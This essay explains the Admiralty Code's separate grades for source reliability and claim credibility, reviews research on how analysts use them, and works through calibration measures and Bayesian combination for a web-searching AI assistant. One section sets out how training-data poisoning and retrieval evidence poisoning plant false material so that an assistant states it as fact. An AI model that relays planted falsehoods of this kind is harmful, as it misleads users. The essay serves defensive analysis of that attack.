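# Grading source reliability and claim credibility in AI outputs when inputs may be deceptive

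## What does it mean to grade a source and a claim separately?

Intelligence services and many police forces give two grades to each report they receive. The source reliability grade records how far they can trust whoever supplied the report, based mainly on that supplier's past record. The claim credibility grade records how likely the report itself is to be true, based mainly on how well it fits other evidence. The best-known system, the Admiralty Code, writes the two grades as a letter and a number, such as B2. AI assistants that search the web face much the same problem, because they read documents written by strangers and have to tell a user what to believe.

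Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a factory has stopped production. The assistant searches the web and finds one regional news site reporting that it has, and two other sites repeating the story. It answers that production has stopped and lists three links.

The answer may well be right, but the three links look like three independent sources when there is only one. The user also can't tell from them whether the regional site has a good record, whether anything apart from its story points to a shutdown, or whether somebody with a grudge against the factory's owner planted the story. Adding "90% confident" to the answer would not help much, because a single figure combines all these doubts without showing which one matters.

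### The Admiralty Code

The code comes from the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a practitioners' guide, dates it to 1939, when the Director of Naval Intelligence needed a way to sort many reports from ships, agents and allied services without attaching a long written caveat to each. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division during the war, later credited the scheme to the director, John Godfrey. American services also adopted it, and a CIA draft essay on the wording of estimates (1964) described the "letter-number device" as standard with attachés and other reporting services. According to Hanson's *The Admiralty Code* (2015), many police departments, intelligence agencies and defence organisations, including the US Army, now use it.

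NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, in the ratification draft of its Edition B, divides the processing of information into five steps: collation, evaluation, analysis, integration and interpretation. Staff log and group incoming reports during collation, then assign each item a letter and a number during evaluation. A grade such as B2 therefore applies to a raw report and is not a forecast. The finished assessment has its own probability band (60% to 90% counts as "likely") and a level of confidence in the evidence behind it.

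The table gives both scales. The labels are NATO's, and the descriptions condense those in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

| Letter | Source reliability | Basis | Number | Claim credibility | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability | 1 | Completely credible (in other versions, "confirmed") | Other independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information |
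| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time | 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt; has given valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible, but no other information on the subject |
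| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; other information contradicts it |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement | 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

NATO's text uses "collection capability" where the table uses "source", because the information may come from a radar or a camera as well as a person. The evaluator relies on the known accuracy of the system when grading a sensor, but grading a person depends much more on the evaluator's own judgement, including whether that person had access to what they report. Hanson also applies the idea to publications such as *Nature* or Wikipedia and to methods such as DNA testing, so the scheme can cover a news site too.

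The worst grades are E for a source and 5 for a claim. F and 6 come below them in the table, but F means that the evaluator has no record of the source, and 6 means that there is nothing to test the claim against. Hanson treats F6 evidence as not yet on the scale. A first-time informant or a newly discovered website starts at F. A program that converted the letters into scores from six down to one would therefore make a bad mistake by ranking an unknown source below a known liar.

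Pangea Research considers F6 the most common grade for material from the open web, which points to a weakness of the code outside its original use. It came from naval intelligence, which dealt with sources that reported repeatedly. On social media, an old account under a verified name and an account opened this morning may both get an F, although no sensible analyst would trust them equally.

The line between 4 and 6 is also less clear than it looks in the table. Icard describes a 4 as a claim that is possible but on which there is no other information. That is hard to distinguish from a 6, which means there is no basis for a judgement. *Source Reliability*, a manual for analysts of cyber threats, reserves 4 for claims that conflict with other reporting. Two evaluators following their respective instructions could therefore grade the first report of a factory closure differently, one giving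 it a 4 and the other a 6, when there is no other information to compare it with.

### Reading the grades

B2 means that a usually reliable source reports something that is probably true. A5 means that a completely reliable source reports something improbable. The source has an excellent record, but other information contradicts what it now reports. E1 means that an unreliable source reports something that independent sources confirm.

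Grades such as A1 or E5 need little thought, because the source and claim ratings agree. Hanson finds mixed grades harder. For a B5, a very surprising claim from a normally reliable source, he advises caution and an open mind until more information arrives. If that claim and a few more like it prove wrong, the source may drop to a C. For an E2, a plausible claim from a source with a bad record, he would look closely at the source's motive for informing.

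Combining the two grades into one number hides these differences. A5 and E1 might both come out in the middle, but the analyst has to handle them differently. With an A5, the analyst needs to find out why a reliable source reported an improbable claim, and whether it misread something or somebody misled it. With an E1, the analyst can rely on the sources that confirm the claim and hardly needs the unreliable one.

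The factory story shows how the number is meant to guard against mistaking repetition for confirmation. If the assistant has no record for the regional site, the letter is F. The two sites that repeat the story don't improve the number, because a 1 requires independent confirmation, and *Source Reliability* states explicitly that reports drawn from one shared summary do not provide it. Independence depends on evidence lineage, the path from an original observation to the page that someone reads. Here all three paths lead back to one newsroom, although the three links suggest a 1. The report is an F3 if it agrees with some of what else is known about the factory, such as a fall in orders, and an F6 if there is nothing to compare it with.

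The manual also gives the copy a lower rating. In its example, a government advisory gets an A2, while the same claim in a company's blog post summarising that advisory gets no better than a 3, or a 4 if the post doesn't cite the advisory. This is a sensible warning about copies, but the number is meant to rate how likely a claim is to be true, and a claim doesn't become less likely because a blog has repeated it. The blog's readers are less able to check the claim, but the code has no separate place to record that.

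### Why the two scales stay apart

NATO tells evaluators to consider reliability and credibility independently, so that neither rating influences the other. The simplest reason is that a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular claim is true. A careful reporter can mistake a two-week maintenance stop for a closure, and a habitual liar can tell the truth when it is useful.

Grading separately also lets a source's letter grade change with its record. The letter covers many reports and should change as those reports prove true or false. If every report inherited its source's grade, no report could ever lower that grade. Inheritance would also lead to double counting. If an evaluator gives a claim a 2 because its source is a B, a reader who weighs both grades counts the source's record twice.

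Hanson's main example is the loss of the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney* in November 1941. Nobody from the *Sydney* survived, so the only witnesses were the crew of the *Kormoran*, a German raider disguised as a Dutch merchant ship. They told their captors that the *Sydney* had come within about 1,000 yards, that they had opened fire with guns and torpedoes, and that they had last seen her burning on the horizon. Hanson suggests that the Germans might have rated a D or an E as sources. They were enemy prisoners, and their interrogators had threatened some of them with a war crimes charge, which gave them a reason to lie.

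The Germans' claims deserved a range of credibility grades. Two were very hard to believe: that an experienced captain had ignored his navy's procedure for approaching a suspicious ship, and that a cruiser had gone down with all hands without blowing up. Many of the other details were plausible but unverified, and Hanson would give those no better than a 3. The searchers instead distrusted the whole German account so thoroughly that they looked for the wrecks far from where the German captain had said his ship sank, although no physical evidence counted against that position. A claim-by-claim grade of E3 or E6 would have kept it on the list of places to look. A search team finally found both ships in 2008, in the general area that the German accounts had indicated.

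If a news site's last hundred stories held up, its readers have some reason to believe the next one. Pangea Research therefore overstates the rule of separation when it writes that a track record reveals nothing about whether a particular report is accurate today. NATO's instruction is better understood as a rule about recording. Evaluators record evidence about the source and evidence about the claim separately, and someone still has to combine the two afterwards. Experiments reviewed by Icard have found that evaluators also struggle to follow the instruction.

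Hanson and Pangea Research disagree about whether the scheme covers motive. Hanson counts it as part of the letter grade, along with reputation and competence, while Pangea Research lists it among the things the code has no field for. The difference matters when a source may be lying on purpose, because a clean record does not protect against a source that has just acquired a reason to deceive.

### How to test a confidence figure

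When AI systems express doubt, they often use a single number, such as "I am 90% confident that the factory has stopped production." If researchers have many such numbers, they can check them against what turns out to be true.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove right. A well-calibrated system that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence gets about 90 of them right. A system that gets only 60 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

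The expected calibration error (ECE) combines these gaps into one number for a whole test. The researcher groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here there is only one group, so the ECE is its gap, 0.30.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average of (p − o)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each of the 60 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 40 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.6 + 32.4 = 33, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.33. Lower scores are better, so a system that expressed complete uncertainty by answering "50%" every time would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

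Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well a system's stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system that states 90% confidence in every answer scores 0.5, however accurate it is.

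The same 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, give very different results depending on the confidence attached to them:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the 60 right, 80% on the 40 wrong | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |

The system in the second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to believe. The one in the third row has the worst calibration of the three, yet a user who learned to discard everything below 90% would never be misled. Neither ECE nor AUROC is enough by itself. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it can't show which of the two is poor.

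All of these measures are averages over a set of questions, which limits their use when somebody is trying to deceive. A system might be right 90% of the time on ordinary news. But someone who plants a false story about a factory chooses that factory deliberately, so the system's average on ordinary news is weak evidence of whether it is right about that story.

### Where deception enters an AI system

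NATO defines deception as measures that mislead an adversary through the "manipulation, distortion or falsification of evidence", and it tells analysts to be cautious of whatever evidence they have. It discusses deception at the interpretation stage, some steps after the evaluator has assigned the letter and the number. With an AI assistant, false evidence can enter at two points, and it is much more likely to be graded at one than at the other.

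One is the data the model learned from. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal values until it predicts text well across a huge collection of documents. Training-data poisoning means planting material in that collection so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Someone might publish hundreds of pages describing the factory as closed, hoping a developer's crawler will collect them for the next model. Months later, the assistant might state the closure as fact without searching for anything. The training process does not normally keep a usable record of which documents led to which answer, so there is no link for the user to open and no obvious source to give a letter grade.

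The other is the material the assistant reads when it answers. In retrieval, an AI system fetches documents and answers from them. It typically turns the user's question into a search, ranks the results, and copies passages from the best ones into the model's input. Evidence poisoning means planting false material in those documents. The attacker needs only a page that ranks high enough for the system to fetch and is convincing enough to change the answer. This requires neither access to the model nor a long wait. In the factory case, a false story on the regional site would be enough, and the two sites that copy it would spread it without further effort from the attacker.

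Evidence poisoning at least leaves something to examine. The site has a name and perhaps a history, the story has a date, and comparing the three texts might show that two of them are copies. A naval officer in 1939 would have used this kind of material to assign a letter and a number.

### One figure, three links or two grades

Separate grades can tell a user more than a single confidence figure or a list of citations. In the factory case, the assistant could reply with three links, which would let the user check the story but hide the fact that it has one origin. It could say that a shutdown is 80% likely, which would help someone deciding whether to order parts elsewhere but leave out the basis for the figure. Or it could grade the report F3, meaning that the site has no known record and the story is plausible but nobody has independently confirmed it. The F3 grade suggests looking for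 a second origin or telephoning the factory.

Grading the two separately also has drawbacks. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, class the two grades as "meta-informational attributes", or information about information, and somebody has to produce them. If the assistant does, it may have to rely on pages that the deceiver wrote. *Source Reliability* warns against using the ratings to automate decisions about trust, and an AI system that graded its own sources would come close to doing so. An assistant could also be too cautious. Hanson observes that an inquirer who marks nearly everything as uncertain will never make an erroneous judgement and will probably never make a decision either, and an assistant that graded most of the web F6 would be in that position. Separate grades are worth having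 only if they convey information that a single grade would lose, and if that information remains useful against an opponent who knows how the grading works.

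## Do analysts use the two grades as intended?

Two grades carry more information than one only if evaluators judge the source and the claim separately and readers interpret the grades in roughly the same way. Army researchers began testing both steps in the 1960s. People find both hard, although some of the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

### Assigning the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades that officers gave to reports during US Army field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Icard gives counts for 695 graded reports. On 608 of them (87%), the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone accounted for 518 of the 695 (75%).

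Matching grades can be correct. Good sources mostly send good reports, so an exercise with decent sources should produce many B2s. Habit could also produce them, even if officers didn't confuse the two scales. If officers chose B four times out of five and independently chose 2 four times out of five, 64% of reports would be graded B2. The other grades are therefore better evidence of whether officers confuse the scales. Of the 177 reports not graded B2, 90 have matching grades, although only five of the other 35 possible combinations match.

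According to Icard's list, no officer gave a report from an unreliable source anything better than a 5, and every report from an unknown source got a 6. No officer used F3, which would suit the factory story, or A5 or E1, the grades that show most clearly why the scales are separate. Officers sometimes doubted a report from a good source, but they rarely let other evidence raise a report's grade above its source's. When the letter and the number differed in rank, the letter was better in 75 cases and the number in 12.

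*The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) offers a possible reason. According to Kelly and colleagues' summary of its findings, evaluators may use source reliability as a cue for claim credibility, but not the other way round. For example, an evaluator who has graded a source B might then grade its claim 2 on that basis.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, thought it reasonable to base the accuracy grade on the source's reliability when the evaluator knows nothing else, because the source's record is then the best guide to whether the report is true. Under the code, the grade in that situation should be a 6, "truth cannot be judged", but an evaluator who believes the report may understandably prefer a 2, "probably true". That 2 counts the source's reliability twice, which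 separate grades are meant to prevent.

The number also seems to be the harder grade to get right. Samet describes a follow-up study by Baker and Mace in which officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which their instructors had a model answer. The officers' letters differed from it about 15% of the time and their numbers 49%. A flow chart of simple questions designed to lead officers to the right grade did not help. The model answer was only the instructors' judgment, and some of the differences may have been as small as a 2 in place of a 3. The gap still makes sense, because an evaluator can look up a source's record, but to grade a claim they have to find out what else is known, decide how well the claim fits, and check whether the reports that seem to confirm it are independent.

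The wording of the scales is also vague. "Usually reliable" could describe a source that is right in 55% of its reports or in 95%. It doesn't specify how many reports the evaluator should have seen, or whether a good record on troop movements counts when the source reports on supplies. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that methods like this hide the evaluator's subjectivity when they should guide it. A B2 looks like a measurement, but two careful people could follow the same instructions and disagree. Irwin and Mandel would replace the all-purpose scale with flexible guidelines suited to the context, and they list questions analysts could routinely ask themselves.

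### What readers make of the grades

Samet studied 37 US Army captains who had nearly finished a career course in military intelligence. Twenty-one of them had used the grades before the course, for a median of about a year. On a fill-in-the-blanks quiz about the labels, the group got 64% right.

After rereading the manual, the captains imagined that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two grades, and estimated the missing grade from the other. Ten gave every possible grade the same one-in-six chance, as if the letter and number were unrelated. The other 27 expected the two grades to match. Given a C, they thought a 3 most likely, a 2 more likely than a 1, and a 4 more likely than a 5. Samet credits the ten with following the manual strictly, but the 27 better predicted the grades their colleagues would give.

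Two further tasks measured how much each grade affected the captains' judgments. In one, the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps, and the captains had two reports, each naming a different camp. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. Over 100 pairs, the captains sided with the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% of the time when they repeated the task two weeks later. In the other task, they estimated the probability of an attack for each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5. The table shows nine of the averages.

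| Claim credibility | A: completely reliable | C: fairly reliable | E: unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: confirmed by other sources | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3: possibly true | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5: improbable | 38% | 25% | 14% |

Readers gave an E1 an estimate of 75%, almost twice their estimate for an A5. On average, one step on the number scale moved the estimate about as far as two steps on the letter scale. These readers therefore relied more on the number grade, which evaluators are more likely to get wrong, judging by Baker and Mace's results.

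The captains' individual estimates varied widely around these averages. When they saw only one grade, some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that the report was true and others took it to mean 80%. The range was the same for "possibly true". They agreed much more on the order of the grades, with an average rank correlation between two captains of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most would therefore rank a B2 report above a C3, but they could disagree widely on how likely either was to be true. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, so the results probably overstate how well the scheme works.

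Kelly and colleagues cite another of Samet's results, from a comparison of the two tasks. A captain who thought an attack more likely given an A3 report than a C1 should also have assigned the A3 a higher probability. In about a third of cases the probabilities were equal or in the opposite order, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. The one-third figure does not appear in Samet's Army report, which describes individual captains' numerical interpretations as relatively consistent. Both findings can be true, because a captain can give much the same numbers two weeks later and still contradict them when comparing two reports directly. The one-third figure also includes ties, which are a milder failing than contradictions.

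Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), then repeated it with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six grades with no report attached. Four were the extreme combinations A1, A5, E1 and E5, and the other two paired a middling grade with an extreme one, such as A3 and C1. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one on trustworthiness, so that the researchers could see how much their answers changed.

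Both grades had large, nearly equal effects. Among the analysts, the effect size (generalised eta squared) was 0.51 for source reliability and 0.48 for claim credibility. Among the public, it was 0.27 and 0.26. The analysts rated an E1 as slightly more accurate than an A5, but showed no preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The public showed no preference in any of the three pairs.

Trustworthiness was the exception. Analysts rated the information with the better source as more trustworthy in all three pairs, and the public did so in two, although both groups were asked about the information, not its source. Wording therefore matters when designing a graded answer, because a reader who asks "can I trust this?" will probably think more about the source than one who asks "is this accurate?" In both groups, accuracy ratings predicted whether people would use the information, whatever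 its grade.

It is not clear why Samet's captains favoured the number so strongly when Kelly's participants did not. Kelly and colleagues point out that Samet supplied plausible intelligence, while their own participants saw only grades. The labels may also matter, since a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources" in Samet's version and "completely credible" in Kelly's. The explicit mention of other sources could explain why the captains put E1 so high, though nobody seems to have tested this.

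After a short introduction, the analysts and the public combined the grades in much the same way, although only 13% of the public had come across either scale before, compared with 62% of the analysts. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to show such grades to ordinary users of an AI assistant. However, participants had to answer two questions about the order of the grades before they could continue, so the comparison leaves out people who could not follow the scales at all.

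### Are mixed grades harder to read?

Hanson treats mixed grades such as B5 and E2 as the difficult ones, and Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu appeared to confirm this in 2023. In two small experiments, they asked 57 participants in all to estimate the probability that information with a given grade was accurate, then asked them again later. The answers changed less for matching grades such as A1 and E5 than for conflicting ones such as A5 and E1.

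Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, found that this result depended on the scoring rule. The 2023 rule tended to give lower error to answers near the ends of the scale, where people put A1 and E5. The new rule calculates two error scores for each pair of answers and keeps the larger. Under this rule, the analysts were least consistent on matching grades and most consistent on partly matching ones, such as A3. When the team rescored the 2023 data, the average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for conflicting grades and 0.20 for partly matching grades.

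This doesn't prove that an A1 is harder to read than an A5, because the new rule is mildly biased in the opposite direction and penalises extreme answers. C3 is a fairer comparison because it is a matching grade that people place near the middle of the scale, as they do A5 and E1. The average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Mixed grades may well be somewhat harder to read, but one significant result from a small sample is weak evidence for that.

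### The same problem in Directive 203

Vague criteria also cause problems when officials grade finished analysis. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, the United States introduced Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analytic reports, including one that requires analysts to properly describe the quality and credibility of their sources. An office under the Director of National Intelligence uses a detailed scoring guide to check reports against these standards.

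In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people using the guide reach the same score. They recruited 15 raters with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays. After two hours of training and practice, each rater scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when scores have little in common and 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor, 0.61 for the average of three raters, and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Removing one badly performing criterion, on the use of visual information, raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

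The raters were not intelligence officers, who might agree more closely, but real problems are also messier than invented ones. Averaging several people's scores can make a scale usable even if one person cannot apply it consistently, and Mandel and Irwin have suggested doing the same when grading raw reports. This would reduce errors that vary between evaluators, but not a habit they all share, such as giving a report a 2 because its source is a B.

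Agreement among raters is also a modest goal, because they can all agree on a report that turns out to be wrong. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) considers three ways to judge analysis: whether it complies with such standards, whether it is accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds none of them perfect.

### Icard's three-by-three alternative

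To address these problems, Icard proposes fewer categories with different definitions. He draws on experiments by Mandel and colleagues on how people understand the labels. People took grades 1 to 3 as positive and 4 and 5 as negative, and likewise separated A to C from D and E. They treated 6 and F as middling grades, although the code defines both as the absence of a judgement.

His scheme therefore has three levels for the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and three for the content (true, indeterminate or false). An honest source says exactly what it believes, an imprecise one is vague, and a dishonest one says the opposite of what it believes. Content is indeterminate when it is too vague to be clearly true or false. The table gives Icard's names for the resulting types of message and his ranking of them from best (1) to worst (9).

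| Source | True content | Indeterminate content | False content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Best type (1) | Error-avoidance (2) | Misinformation (4) |
| Imprecise | Omission (3) | Mixed (5) | Dissimulation (7) |
| Dishonest | Subjective lie (6) | Half-truth (8) | Objective lie (9) |

If the regional news site honestly but wrongly reports that the factory has closed, that is misinformation. If its editor believes the factory is running, prints that it has closed, and happens to be right, that is a subjective lie. Icard ranks the honest mistake above the accidental truth because the dishonest source means to deceive. This makes sense for an officer deciding whether to keep using a source, but the accidental truth is more useful to somebody who only wants to know whether to order parts elsewhere.

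Icard's scheme accounts for dishonesty separately, which the Admiralty Code does not, but it no longer distinguishes careful reporters from careless ones, since both are honest. A bigger problem is that its categories describe what a message really is, which the evaluator usually doesn't know yet. The "indeterminate" category doesn't solve this, because it covers vague content, not clear claims that nobody has been able to check. Icard addresses the problem with a formal logic in which the officer starts with the claim's credibility and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. He shows that the results, once grouped into nine, fall in the same order as his table. This checks the scheme's internal consistency but doesn't test whether officers would find it easier to use. In 2025, Kelly and colleagues still listed a comparison of Icard's categories with the Admiralty Code as future work.

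### Are the scales or their users at fault?

Samet asked his captains this question. More than four-fifths blamed officers' inability to assess and interpret the grades, and the rest blamed the scales. Yet 24 of the 37 also said that they could not truly judge the source and the claim independently, and 21 wanted a single scale. Samet himself blamed the scales, and proposed that evaluators combine everything they know, including the source's record, into one probability that the report is true.

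His results show that people struggle with the scheme, but they are weak grounds for abandoning the distinction between source reliability and claim credibility. The experiments measured whether people were consistent and whether they agreed with each other or with their instructors. None gave some readers two grades and others a single probability, then compared how accurately each group judged reports whose truth the researchers already knew. Two grades may therefore still lead to better judgments than a single probability, even when people use the grades badly.

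Samet also wanted to keep source reliability. He wanted a running record for each source, possibly with separate ratings for different kinds of information. The record would help manage intelligence collection and provide an estimate when the evaluator knew only who had sent the report.

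## How do two grades become one probability?

Readers need to combine the two grades into at least a rough probability before they can decide whether to order parts from another factory. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The calculations below assume the source is honest but fallible, because a source that lies on purpose needs different numbers.

### Bayes' rule and the factory

Suppose that, before reading any report that the factory has stopped, a user thinks there is a 20% chance that it has, because orders are falling. This is the prior probability. The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

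Suppose also that the regional news site reports a stoppage 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, perhaps because it mistakes a maintenance stop for a closure. The likelihood ratio is then eight, meaning the report is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after a report as P(claim | report) = P(report | claim) × P(claim) / P(report). Dividing this by the same expression for the claim being false cancels P(report) and leaves a simpler form:

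posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the factory, the odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or two to one, which is a probability of 0.67. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such factories, 200 have stopped, and the site reports 160 of them as stopped. The other 800 are running, but the site wrongly reports 80 of them as stopped, so 160 of its 240 reports are right.

Now suppose the factory has a full order book and the prior is only 0.01. The posterior odds are 1/99 × 8 ≈ 0.08, or a probability of about 0.075. The site is just as careful as before, but the same story is now probably false, so a source grade alone doesn't determine how likely a report is to be true.

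*From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on how intelligence services learn from human sources, treats source reliability as the likelihood and claim credibility as the prior. It criticises the Admiralty Code for listing the two values without multiplying them. It also attributes some intelligence failures to analysts who used only one value. Some analysts believed trusted sources about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible the laboratories were. In 1973, Israeli analysts relied on their priors and ignored human sources who warned of Egypt's plan to attack.

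However, the letter grade is an awkward substitute for a likelihood ratio, because it reflects the share of a source's past reports that proved true, and that share depends on what the source writes about. With the same standards, the regional site would be right in 67% of its stoppage reports about struggling factories and 7.5% of those about healthy ones. To estimate the likelihood ratio, an evaluator also needs to know how often the site correctly printed nothing, which its archive doesn't show.

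If the letter worked as a likelihood ratio and the number as a prior, changing the letter would multiply the odds by the same factor whatever the number. Samet's captains came fairly close to this. Judging by their average estimates, moving from E to A multiplied the odds by 3.8 when the number was 5, by 4.3 when it was 3, and by 8 when it was 1. The last figure is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the average for A1 had been 93% instead of 96%, it would have been about 4.

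### What a second report adds

Suppose another site with the same error rates also reports the stoppage. The two sites are independent if, once we know whether the factory has stopped, knowing one site's report doesn't help us predict the other's. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the odds become 0.25 × 8 × 8 = 16 and the probability rises to 0.94.

If the other site copies everything the regional site prints, its report would have appeared whether the story was true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.67 no matter how many more copies appear.

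Partial copying falls between these cases. If the other site copies half the time and does its own reporting otherwise, it will repeat a true story with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6.

| How often the other site copies | Likelihood ratio of its report | Probability of a stoppage after both reports |
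|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 0.94 |
| One time in ten | 4.3 | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Always | 1 | 0.67 |

Even occasional copying makes a shared mistake much more likely. If the other site copies one time in ten, the chance that it repeats a false story nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

This is why "confirmed by other sources" means little without evidence lineage. A 2003 NATO standard, which *From Unreliable Sources* quotes from Irwin and Mandel, rightly gives a report a 1 only if the evaluator is certain it originated separately from the existing information. But the standard also allows a 2 when nobody can guarantee independence, if the quantity and quality of earlier reports seem to establish the claim. Many copies of a single report could meet that condition.

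*From Unreliable Sources* objects that the number grade also confuses priors with confirmation, since independent reports are new evidence. This is a smaller problem than lineage, because evidence that has already arrived belongs in the prior for the next report, as long as the evaluator counts each report only once.

The paper recommends tracing each report back to its origin and estimating how much information is preserved at each step. If someone preserves 50% of a story and the source who hears it from them preserves 90% of that, the combined figure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This measures how accurately the story was passed on, not the probability that it is true.

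Even very poor sources can provide strong evidence when they agree independently. In the paper's example, an analyst asks two people for a seven-digit code that neither can remember, and both guess the same number. The chance of them matching by luck is one in ten million. The analyst still has to rule out a common origin, such as the number of a well-known taxi firm. Agreement that a factory has stopped is much weaker evidence, because two careless sites can easily make the same yes-or-no mistake. If both sites name the same day and the same broken furnace, luck is unlikely to explain the match, and the analyst mainly needs to find out whether one copied the other.

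### How a surprising claim affects trust in its source

So far we have assumed that the site's error rates are known. Usually a reader is unsure how reliable a source is and can treat what it reports as a clue to its reliability.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this for scientific instruments. An instrument is either reliable and always reports the truth, or it is a randomiser that gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. The factory site fits this model if it has a 70% chance of being reliable and, when unreliable, reports a stoppage one time in three. The probability that it reports a stoppage is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8 if there is one and 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 if there isn't, as before.

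Let h be the prior probability of the claim, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source makes the claim anyway. After the report, the probability that the source is reliable is

rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

With a prior of 0.2, trust in the site falls from 0.70 to 0.58. With a prior of 0.01, it falls to 0.065, and with a prior of 0.5, it rises to 0.78. Trust rises when the claim's prior probability (h) is higher than a randomiser's chance of making the claim (a), and falls when it is lower.

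The earlier result of 0.075 for the healthy factory already includes this loss of trust. A reader who then lowered it further because the site now looked unreliable would be counting the surprise twice.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares this model with one by Olsson and Angere, in which a source can fall anywhere between always right and always wrong. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst possible source provides no information. Olsson and Angere also allow "anti-reliable" sources, whose reports are evidence against what they claim.

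The team tested whether people revise their trust in this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after reading a claim by that speaker. Some claims were expected, such as a nurse recommending plenty to drink for a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as a nurse recommending valium for it. Expected claims raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. When the team repeated the experiment with 79 people, expected claims raised the ratings by a similar amount (0.51 points), but unexpected ones lowered them by only 0.2 points, which could have been chance.

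Another experiment, with 416 people, avoided mentioning reliability. Participants found a neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing if the speaker had previously said something expected rather than unexpected. So people do seem to judge sources by their claims, though the evidence that surprising claims lower trust is less consistent than the evidence that plausible ones raise it.

The same study found that a claim became less convincing when participants learned that it came from an unreliable speaker, such as a drug addict. The average drop was 0.72 points in one sample and 1.73 in another. Collins and colleagues take this as support for Olsson and Angere's model. But participants first rated each claim without a named speaker, and may have imagined an ordinary, fairly trustworthy one. Learning who the speaker was could then have removed some support for the claim without providing evidence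 against it.

Judging sources by their claims also has a drawback. Participants knew only that the unexpected claims seemed unlikely, not that they were false. A reader who is wrongly convinced that the factory is running will distrust the first site to report accurately that it has stopped. Collins and colleagues suggest that this process contributes to political polarisation.

*From Unreliable Sources* rejects the related practice of inferring that sources are reliable because they agree. It follows Olsson in arguing that the reliability of one source doesn't depend on that of another. But Bayes' rule still requires a reader who is unsure of the sources, and knows they are independent, to trust them somewhat more when they agree. In the factory example with a prior of 0.2, an independent second report raises trust in the regional site from 0.58 to 0.82, while a copy leaves it at 0.58. The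 objection is a good practical warning, because a reader who mistakes a copy for an independent report will trust both the claim and its source too much.

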